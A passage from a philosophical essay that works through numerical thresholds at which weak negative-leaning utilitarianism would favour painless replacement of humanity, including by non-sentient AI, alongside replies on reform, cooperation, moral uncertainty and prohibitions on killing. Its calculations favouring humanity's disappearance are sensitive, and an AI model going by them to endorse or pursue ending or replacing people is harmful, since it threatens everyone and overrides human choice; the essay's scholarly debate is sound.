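All of these thresholds treat each animal's score as a net amount. For someone who weighs moments rather than lives, Norwood's score of 3 for a broiler could become negative. If it consists of 6 units of happiness and 3 of suffering, a person who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness would score the bird at 6 − 9 = −3 and count all 10 billion broilers as a loss.

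How long farming continues also matters. If the human future lasts a hundred generations and people stop farming animals after the first, farmed animals add on average only a hundredth as much suffering per generation. With Shields's scores and an animal point worth a third of a human one, the threshold then rises from 1.1 to 10.9. Browning and Veit accept that veganism or meat grown from cells might end farming, but they don't think we can count on it without more effort than people are making now. So far, farming has grown since 1961, when farmed chickens outnumbered people by less than a billion.

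### Wild animals

Farmed animals are a small fraction of all animals. Browning and Veit estimate that about a hundred billion vertebrates live on land and a million billion in the oceans, more than 100,000 for every person. They leave out insects and other invertebrates because it is less certain that these can feel.

Many writers think wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment, mainly because of how they reproduce. A cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of each pair's offspring survive to replace their parents. The others starve or get eaten, most of them very young. If they can feel at all, dying may make up most of what they experience.

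But a large number of bad lives needn't contain a large amount of suffering, because the lives are so short. A million young fish that each suffer for one minute suffer for slightly less than two years in total. One adult's ten years of mild contentment would outweigh that suffering if contentment and dying were equally intense. If dying were ten times as intense, the suffering would equal about 19 years of contentment, more than the adult's ten. The balance also depends on whether newly hatched larvae feel anything, which nobody knows. Browning and Veit consider suffering widespread in the wild but doubt that it outweighs good experiences.

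Wild animals might not become more numerous if humanity disappeared. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and much of it would return to forest and grassland. People would also stop catching the one to three trillion wild fish they now catch each year. But fields are full of insects, mice and worms, and a forest may not contain more animals than the field it replaces. Browning and Veit point out that even a mass extinction would reduce the number of species without necessarily reducing the number of animals, because pests do well around people and a warmer climate could let insects spread north and south. If the AIs that replaced humanity covered the land with solar panels and data centers, very few wild animals might be left.

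So we need a version of the threshold that allows for animals on both sides. Let H and S be total happiness and suffering if humanity continues, now including animals, and let H′ and S′ be the happiness and suffering of the animals that remain after replacement. Replacement is better when

w(S − S′ − T) > H − H′.

Suppose humanity has the 930 units of happiness and 270 of suffering from the 100-life example, counted moment by moment. Farmed animals have 100 units of happiness and 300 of suffering, and they disappear if humanity does. Wild animals have 500 units of happiness and 600 of suffering while humanity exists. The threshold for a painless replacement then depends on what happens to the wild animals.

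| Wild animals after replacement | Threshold weight |
|---|---|
| None left | 1.3 |
| As many as before | 1.8 |
| 20% more | 2.1 |
| 50% more | 2.9 |
| Twice as many | None: continuing is better at every weight |

In the bottom row, replacement removes 570 units of human and farm suffering but adds 600 in the wild, so giving suffering more weight makes replacement look worse. People who think wild animals live miserably therefore have a reason to oppose replacement if it would create more of them, but to favor it if it would wipe them out.

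This still holds for a weak negative-leaning utilitarian if wild animals are somewhat happier. If the two figures were swapped, giving wild animals 600 units of happiness and 500 of suffering, their lives would be net-positive without extra weight on suffering but net-negative at any weight above 1.2. If their number doubled after replacement, the threshold for favoring replacement would be 6.1, compared with 1.8 if their number stayed the same. *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals* (2020) discusses a complaint that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would have to want fewer wild animals if the animals' wellbeing were negative. A weak negative-leaning utilitarian would want fewer of them even if their wellbeing were slightly positive.

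The simplest assumptions are that livestock farming ends with humanity and that wild animals fare the same either way. The first is plausible, but if people vanished overnight, nobody would feed or water the animals in sheds, and billions of chickens would die slowly of thirst. We should include this in the transition suffering T, although it would be small compared with decades of farming. We make the second only for convenience, since we don't know whether the number of wild animals would rise or fall.

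### Expected happiness and suffering

If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Browning and Veit cite a low-end estimate of a million billion future people, about 100,000 times the number alive now. People might take animals with them to other planets. Early settlers could farm them for protein, and settlers who tried to make a whole planet habitable would create ecosystems that soon held vast numbers of wild animals.

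The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that counting animals would probably change quantitative results about the far future by no more than one or two orders of magnitude. Browning and Veit disagree, but even one order of magnitude would matter here. If counting animals multiplied total suffering by ten and left total happiness unchanged, a happiness-to-suffering ratio of 50 would fall to 5.

Since we can't know which future we will get, we again need expected totals for H and S. Suppose the future will be either good, with 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, or terrible, with no happiness and 100 units of suffering. If the chance of the terrible future is 1%, expected happiness is 0.99 × 100 = 99 and expected suffering is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. The ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering is then about 50.

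| Chance of the terrible future | Expected happiness | Expected suffering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 99 | 1.99 | 50 |
| 10% | 90 | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| 25% | 75 | 25.75 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 50 | 50.5 | 0.99 |

A 1% chance of the terrible future halves the ratio because the good future contains so little suffering that the terrible one then accounts for half of all expected suffering. Someone with a weight of 3.1 would favor painless replacement only if the chance of the terrible future were above 24%. With a weight of 10 the threshold falls to 8.3%, and with a weight of 100 any chance above zero is enough.

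The ratio also depends on how much suffering the terrible future would contain. If it contained 1,000 units instead of 100, a 1% chance of it would bring the ratio down to 9, almost as low as with a 10% chance of the smaller disaster. So a person can be very confident that things will go well and still get a low ratio, if the unlikely disaster involves enough suffering.

### Gloor on downside-focused views

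Lukas Gloor, who works on preventing large amounts of future suffering, calls a moral view downside-focused if it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, given what we know about the world. An upside-focused view mainly recommends making very good futures more likely. The distinction depends on what a view recommends in practice, so someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could hold a downside-focused view if preventing disasters were much easier than creating utopias.

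Adding a middling future, in which life carries on much as it does now, with 1 unit of happiness and 1 of suffering, shows how the suffering weight, w, affects this. Moving one percentage point of probability from the middling future to the good one adds 0.99 units of happiness and leaves suffering unchanged, so it is worth 0.99 at any weight. Moving a point from the terrible future to the middling one is worth 0.01 × (1 + 99w), which is 1 unit if w is 1, about 3 if w is 3, and 99 if w is 100. Someone with a weight of 3 should therefore still work on creating the good future if that is more than three times as easy as preventing the terrible one.

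Gloor thinks that a negative-leaning view clearly counts as downside-focused only if it makes reducing extreme suffering something like 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the greatest happiness. At lower ratios, he says, whether it counts often depends on other details of the view. By that standard, a person with the average survey weight isn't obviously downside-focused.

Gloor worries about suffering risks, or s-risks, which are events that would cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. An s-risk can be part of an otherwise wonderful future. If people settled the galaxy and 99% of them flourished while 1% suffered greatly, those in misery could still far outnumber everyone now alive.

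Gloor doubts that preventing human extinction is a promising goal on a downside-focused view. Earth may be the only place in the observable universe where anyone suffers, and if humanity died out, suffering would probably stay confined to Earth for a long time. If humanity spreads through space, it could create suffering around billions of stars. It could also relieve suffering elsewhere, but space looks empty, so Gloor thinks expansion could create more suffering than it could relieve.

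Gloor doesn't conclude that every catastrophe would reduce expected suffering. He puts the chance that survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic would rebuild, and so only delay the settlement of space, at about 80% to 93%. The rebuilt civilization might be poorer, more divided or crueler, and he thinks things would more likely than not go worse the second time. Preventing such catastrophes can also make the world more stable. He tentatively thinks these benefits of prevention don't fully make up for the greater chance that humanity spreads into space, but he isn't confident.

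Some people reply that humanity should survive and decide later, because wiser descendants could choose to stay on Earth if they concluded that suffering mattered most. Gloor thinks this option is less valuable than it seems, because the worst outcomes are already unlikely if careful and compassionate people are in control. The danger comes from futures in which such people aren't in control, and nobody would use the option then.

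Gloor treats extinction caused by AI differently from other extinction, because an AI with its own goals might settle space in humanity's place. It might run simulations or use workers that can suffer, or it might fight and threaten rival AIs. He therefore thinks work on giving AI systems the right goals is probably good on downside-focused views, though he cautions that an AI that nearly shares human values might cause more suffering than one with random goals.

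We have assumed so far that the successors create no suffering beings, and the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. In the example with a 1% chance of the terrible future, expected suffering is 1.99 units if humanity continues. If the successors had a 2% chance of bringing about the terrible future themselves, they would add 2 units of expected suffering. Replacement would then cause more expected suffering than it prevented, so giving suffering more weight could not justify it.

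### Will people create good futures on purpose?

MacAskill's main reason for optimism is that people sometimes create good things because they are good, but rarely create bad things because they are bad. Parents, doctors and reformers try to improve lives, while hardly anyone devotes a career to causing as much misery as possible. If future people had the power to shape whole planets, some would probably use it to create enormous happiness, and very few to create enormous suffering. On this argument, a near-best future is much more likely than a near-worst one.

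The argument is persuasive about the worst possible future, because it is hard to see who would want it. But most large-scale suffering has been a side effect of something else. Nobody keeps hens in cages because they want hens to suffer. According to Our World in Data, surveys around the world show that most people find common farming practices unacceptable, even in countries where people eat a lot of meat. Their disapproval hasn't ended the use of cages, because cheap eggs are convenient and the hens are out of sight.

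An optimist can answer that technology should make this kind of suffering easier to avoid. If people want eggs and don't want hens to suffer, they will switch once they can buy the same food made without hens. A richer civilization could afford to make everything this way, even if most of its members cared only slightly about suffering.

That reply works if people notice the suffering and can avoid it without giving up much. They might not notice it in a digital mind that did useful work and never complained. Competition could also make it harder to avoid. If one group stops to check whether its machines or colonies cause suffering, and a rival doesn't care, the rival can expand faster and end up controlling more of space. Gloor also lists hatred and sadism as dangers, since a small minority with advanced technology could do great harm even if no one else shared its aims.

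Numerical estimates of the long-run ratio are little more than guesses, and some don't specify happiness and suffering separately. Gloor estimates that if people or their successors settle space, a near-paradise is about 40 times less likely than a future with much less happiness. He also thinks that futures of almost pure suffering are very unlikely. This puts most of the probability on mixed futures, which the two-outcome example leaves out.

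Suppose that a mixed future has 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and that the near-paradise has 100 and 1, like the good future above. If the mixed future is 40 times as likely as the near-paradise, the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering is 500/201, or about 2.5. The near-paradise provides a fifth of the expected happiness despite being so unlikely. If it were ten times as large, with 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, the ratio would be about 6.7.

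Gloor says certain news could raise his estimated chance of some kind of utopia to as much as 10%. One example is many countries outlawing factory farming within a few decades, especially for reasons other than cost. With a 10% chance of the original near-paradise and a 90% chance of the mixed future, expected happiness is 19 units and expected suffering is 4.6, for a ratio of 4.1. A person who weights suffering 3.1 times as heavily as happiness would favor painless replacement at the earlier ratio of 2.5, but would want humanity to continue at a ratio of 4.1.

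## Why a negative balance need not favor replacement

So far we have compared replacement only with the human future we currently expect. But a utilitarian has to choose the best available option, so if people can improve a future that scores below zero, replacement has to beat the improved future as well. Outlawing factory farming, for example, would be a sign that the future will go better, and it would also directly remove a great deal of suffering without replacing anyone.

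### Reform as a third option

At a weight of 5, counted moment by moment, the future of the 100 lives scores −420 and painless replacement scores 0. If reforms could halve the suffering without changing happiness, the future would score 930 − (5 × 135) = +255, so reform would be better than either replacement or an unreformed future.

If reform removes a share r of the suffering, the threshold weight for painless replacement rises from H/S to (H/S)/(1 − r). Halving the suffering therefore doubles the threshold, from 3.44 to 6.89. To bring the score up to zero, reform has to remove 31% of the suffering at a weight of 5, 66% at a weight of 10, and 97% at a weight of 100. The last of these seems too large a change to call reform.

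In the earlier farming example, farmed animals had 100 units of happiness and 300 of suffering, and people had the usual 930 and 270. If wild animals fare the same either way, the total at a weight of 3 on suffering is 1,030 − 1,710 = −680, so painless replacement looks far better than continuing. But if people stopped farming animals, the total would be 930 − 810 = +120, so most of the case for replacing people at this weight is a case for ending animal farming.

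Reform isn't always better than replacement, though, because it may not be available. Those with the power to replace humanity could presumably also do a lot to improve it, but they might be able to destroy it without being able to fix its problems.

Reform may also come too slowly. If it takes three generations, each scoring −420, offsetting that loss takes five reformed generations at +255 each. If humanity lasts fewer than eight generations in total, painless replacement at the start scores higher.

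Later generations may also undo the reform. If a hundred generations lie ahead, the reform has to last for at least 63 of them to bring the total above zero. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many ways of improving the long-term future rival preventing existential catastrophe in expected value, which raises the question of how likely events in our lifetimes are to have very persistent effects. That likelihood matters here too, because a ban on cages that lasts thirty years does little for a future of thousands of years.

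The possibility of reform shows that a utilitarian shouldn't choose replacement, but not that replacement would be a loss if it happened. Suppose people could halve their suffering but never would. On the weak view, at a weight of 5, their painless disappearance would still be better than what they were actually going to do.

### Who approves of killing everyone?

Critics have used R. N. Smart's thought experiment about a painless weapon against negative utilitarians for decades. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made the same kind of argument in 1955, three years before Smart, against a theory of his own. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson says he thinks classical utilitarians, who often press this objection, are in no better position, because their theory also approves of killing everyone in some cases.

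Knutsson collects five cases from earlier writers. The table gives the verdicts of the absolute view, which he defends, and of the classical view. It also adds the verdicts of the weak view. The table assumes that the killing is painless.

| Case | Absolute view | Classical view | Weak view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination: an ordinary future ends | Approves | Approves only if suffering exceeds happiness | Approves if w is above H/S |
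| Paradise with Suffering: a paradise ends, preventing some slight pain | Approves | Disapproves | Disapproves unless w is enormous |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination: a future with more suffering than happiness ends | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Suboptimal Earth: new beings with a greater sum of wellbeing replace everyone | Approves only if suffering doesn't rise | Approves | Approves if the weighted sum is greater |
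| Suboptimal Paradise: slightly happier beings replace people who never suffer | Indifferent if the new beings don't suffer | Approves | Approves if the new beings don't suffer |

The last two cases are most troublesome for classical utilitarians. Knutsson quotes a 1984 version of the problem from Dale Jamieson, who said a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone as long as equally happy people replace them. Philosophers have rarely mentioned this problem since, but they still cite the argument against negative utilitarianism.

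Both cases need successors that are happy, like Tännsjö's blissful robots, so they provide no support for non-sentient succession.

A classical utilitarian might answer that their theory at least justifies killing everyone in fewer cases. Knutsson replies that this means little until someone explains how to count possible cases. In some cases, replacement is better only on the classical view, because it would increase both happiness and suffering. Suppose the successors would have 1,500 units of happiness and 500 of suffering, compared with 930 and 270 for the 100 lives. The classical score rises from 660 to 1,000. On the absolute view, replacement is worse because suffering rises. On the weak view, it is better only if the weight on suffering is below about 2.5.

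So Knutsson's central comparison carries over to the weak view, which can justify both ending an unhappy world and replacing a happy one. But the weak view avoids the absolute view's most embarrassing implication, that we should end a paradise to prevent a headache.

Knutsson's defense of killing as the lesser evil only partly applies to weak negative-leaning views. He points out that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a vet ends an injured animal's suffering or a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill. An absolute negative utilitarian can say that every killing the theory recommends is of this kind. A weak negative-leaning utilitarian with a weight of 5 would prevent 270 units of suffering but also eliminate 930 units of happiness, and has to admit that this is a real loss.

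Knutsson himself doesn't accept any such trade-off, because he denies that anything has positive value for individuals. He says he has never noticed having an experience that was above neutral. Major accomplishments have mostly brought him relief, and he finds a pleasant hour at a spa only less uncomfortable than usual. A weak negative-leaning utilitarian can't give this reply, because the view by definition gives happiness positive value.

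Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, grants that many of the familiar counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have counterparts for classical utilitarianism, and so do little to decide between the two theories. He looks for one without such a counterpart. In his example, either everyone gets a century of bliss followed by a pinprick, or one person gets a century of torture and everyone else feels nothing good or bad. If there are enough people, the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, so a negative utilitarian who simply adds up pain must choose the torture.

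The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* offers counterpart cases for classical utilitarianism, in which one person is tortured so that everybody else gets tiny pleasures. The weak view handles Gustafsson's case easily, because a century of bliss outweighs a pinprick at any reasonable weight on suffering. The tiny pleasures are harder for it, because if the alternative is that nobody feels anything, then at any fixed weight, one tiny pleasure each for enough people would outweigh the torture.

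### Reasons not to try

Even if painless replacement would be better than continuing, attempting it might make things worse. Suppose an attempt causes 30 units of suffering whether or not it succeeds. If suffering has a weight of 5, success scores −150 and failure scores −570. Trying is better than doing nothing only if the chance of success is above 36%. If the alternative is a reform that would score +255, trying is worse even if success is certain.

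Knutsson adds a tactical reason against pursuing replacement, which applies to both negative and classical utilitarians. People who compromise with those who hold other values are more likely to achieve at least their most important goals. Nearly everyone wants to reduce severe suffering and hardly anyone wants humanity to end, so someone who worked toward replacement would turn potential allies into enemies. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* argues that even for negative utilitarians, the difference between no future and a decent one is much smaller than the difference between a decent future and one that goes terribly wrong. On the weak view, a decent future may well be better than none, which makes cooperation even easier.

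The Center for Reducing Suffering borrows a comparison from the video makers Rational Animations. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets in a lottery with some horrifying outcomes, while reducing the risk of those outcomes raises the tickets' average value. People who disagree about how much to prioritize preventing extinction can still share the goal of making those outcomes less likely.

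A stranger argument treats our choices as evidence about what others will choose. A very large universe may contain many agents who reason much as we do. If I decide to override everyone else's values, I should think it somewhat more likely that similar agents elsewhere will override mine. Knutsson notes that this could greatly affect expected value if there are enough of these agents, although one decision is only one piece of evidence. The argument requires a decision theory that counts such evidence as well as the effects an act causes.

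None of this affects how good a world without people would be. If replacement happened by accident, nobody would have betrayed anyone, but the scores would be the same.

### What might come afterward

Even if every sentient being on Earth died, animals that suffer could evolve again, and a new civilization might eventually follow. Suppose there is an even chance of this, and that the newcomers would have the same happiness and suffering as the 100 lives. Expected happiness after replacement is then 465 units, and expected suffering is 135. The threshold for painless replacement stays at 465/135, or 3.44, but the gain at a weight of 5 falls from 420 to 210. If replacement also causes 30 units of transition suffering, the threshold rises to 4.43, compared with 3.88 if nothing evolves. If the newcomers suffered as much but were never happy, the threshold for painless replacement would be 6.89.

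This applies less clearly to replacement by AI than to an empty planet. Successors that covered the Earth with machinery might leave no room for new animals. But even if they created no suffering beings themselves, they might still allow some to evolve.

Knutsson also mentions that people might settle parts of space that crueler aliens would otherwise take. This possibility may not count against replacement by AI, because machines without feelings could occupy the same space.

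Successors that we expect to feel nothing might turn out to suffer, which lowers the expected score of replacement. Replacement is also irreversible, so there may be a reason to wait even when its expected score is higher than that of continuing. Suppose every generation will have the same score, either −420 or +255 with equal probability, and waiting one generation would reveal which. Waiting lowers the expected total by 82.5 units. But it preserves an even chance of gaining 255 units in each later generation, or 127.5 units on average, so it is better in expectation if just one more generation would follow. This assumes that people would accept painless replacement if the score turned out to be negative. If they wouldn't, waiting is no better than continuing regardless.

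### Limits on harming

Many people who care especially about suffering aren't pure utilitarians, because they think rights or duties limit what anyone may do to reduce it. Ajantaival (2023), in *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, explains how even people who see no independent value in happiness can combine a concern for suffering with a duty not to kill, an ideal of good character, or rules that people would agree to live by. People with a weak negative-leaning view of outcomes can do the same.

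We could add the limit as a penalty, treating each killing as bad in itself and subtracting some number of units for it. At a weight of 5, killing the 100 people painlessly makes the outcome 420 units better, so a penalty above 4.2 units per person would make killing them the worse option. If a hundred such generations lay ahead, however, the gain would be 42,000 units, and the penalty would have to exceed 420 per person. A long enough bad future can outweigh any fixed penalty. A strict prohibition, by contrast, forbids the killing however much better the outcome would be.

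Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) presents a negative theory that gives no weight to happiness. It holds that people have two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to govern their own lives, and that frustrating one is as bad as frustrating the other. If humanity collectively chooses to go on despite the suffering, nobody has a duty to press a button that would end it. Those who disagree may end their own lives but not other people's. Häyry thinks extinction would be rational if everyone chose it, though still not a duty.

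Humanity may not be able to accept suffering on behalf of the people who endure it. A prisoner under torture may not consent to that suffering, and a child who will be born next century can't. Häyry partly recognizes this and holds that people have a strong duty not to have children, though other considerations might override it. The limit therefore rules out killing people who want to live, but gives little protection against a gradual replacement in which everyone willingly remains childless.

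Anyone who accepts a limit of this kind can consistently say that replacing humanity with non-sentient AI would be better but that nobody may do it. They might also refuse to overrule the ninety people in the example who rightly judge their own lives good, even though the total for all hundred people is negative.

### Uncertainty among moral theories

Few people are certain that one moral theory is correct. Mogensen discusses a proposal to average the scores that different theories give an outcome, weighted by our confidence in each theory. This requires the theories to share a unit. If a unit of happiness is worth the same in each, someone who is 90% confident in classical utilitarianism and 10% confident in a weight of 40 on suffering should act as if the weight were (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 40) = 4.9. Because 4.9 is above the break-even weight of 3.44, this person should favor painless replacement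 of the 100 lives, despite being 90% confident that it would be a loss of 660 units.

Uncertainty of this kind often makes survival look worse, because the disagreements are one-sided. Mogensen knows of no plausible theory on which inequality is good in itself, so any confidence in theories on which it is bad counts against a future that contains it. The same is true of critical levels, because the plausible ones are zero or positive. Someone equally confident in a critical level of 0 and one of 14 acts roughly as if it were 7, which is enough to favor painless replacement of the 100 lives even with no extra weight on suffering.

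But many theories value knowledge, friendship or the survival of the species, and few count these as bad, so disagreement about their value favors humanity. Theories that forbid killing also count heavily against any attempt at violent replacement, though not against the outcome itself.

The averages depend heavily on how we compare the theories. William MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling theories that have no common unit so that each has equal influence. Mogensen points out that, in one version, the stakes in a choice between two options can then be no higher under one theory than under another. If we applied this to the choice between continuing and painless replacement, the 90% confidence in classical utilitarianism would decide the matter, and the same person with the same beliefs would want humanity to continue.

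### When circumstances change

A critic may find most of these replies unsatisfying, because they would fail if the facts were different. A ruler who could ignore everybody else wouldn't need to cooperate. If the ruler also knew that reform was hopeless, that replacement would be painless and that nothing would evolve afterward, a weak negative-leaning utilitarian who gave suffering enough weight would have to approve of replacement.

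Utilitarians often answer that we shouldn't calculate in such cases. Ajantaival recommends relying on ordinary rules against violence, partly because a society that allowed killing for the greater good would become more hostile and more likely to produce terrible suffering. Case-by-case calculation is for rare, high-stakes situations where the usual rules conflict or might lead to serious mistakes.

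Knutsson doesn't think this kind of reply succeeds for any utilitarian. Good habits might stop someone from killing everyone, but the theory would still imply that the killing was right. The best habits may also differ from person to person, and a theory that favored killing in extreme circumstances might imply that at least one president or dictator should be prepared to do it. A decision about the whole future also surely calls for calculation, if any decision does.

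He is right that the replies don't change the theory's verdict on the imaginary case. But classical utilitarians have the same problem, since their opposition to replacement depends on how happy people are and on what the successors would feel. Someone who wants killing everyone to be wrong whatever the facts needs a prohibition that doesn't depend on consequences. Giving suffering less weight or estimating happiness to be higher can't provide one.
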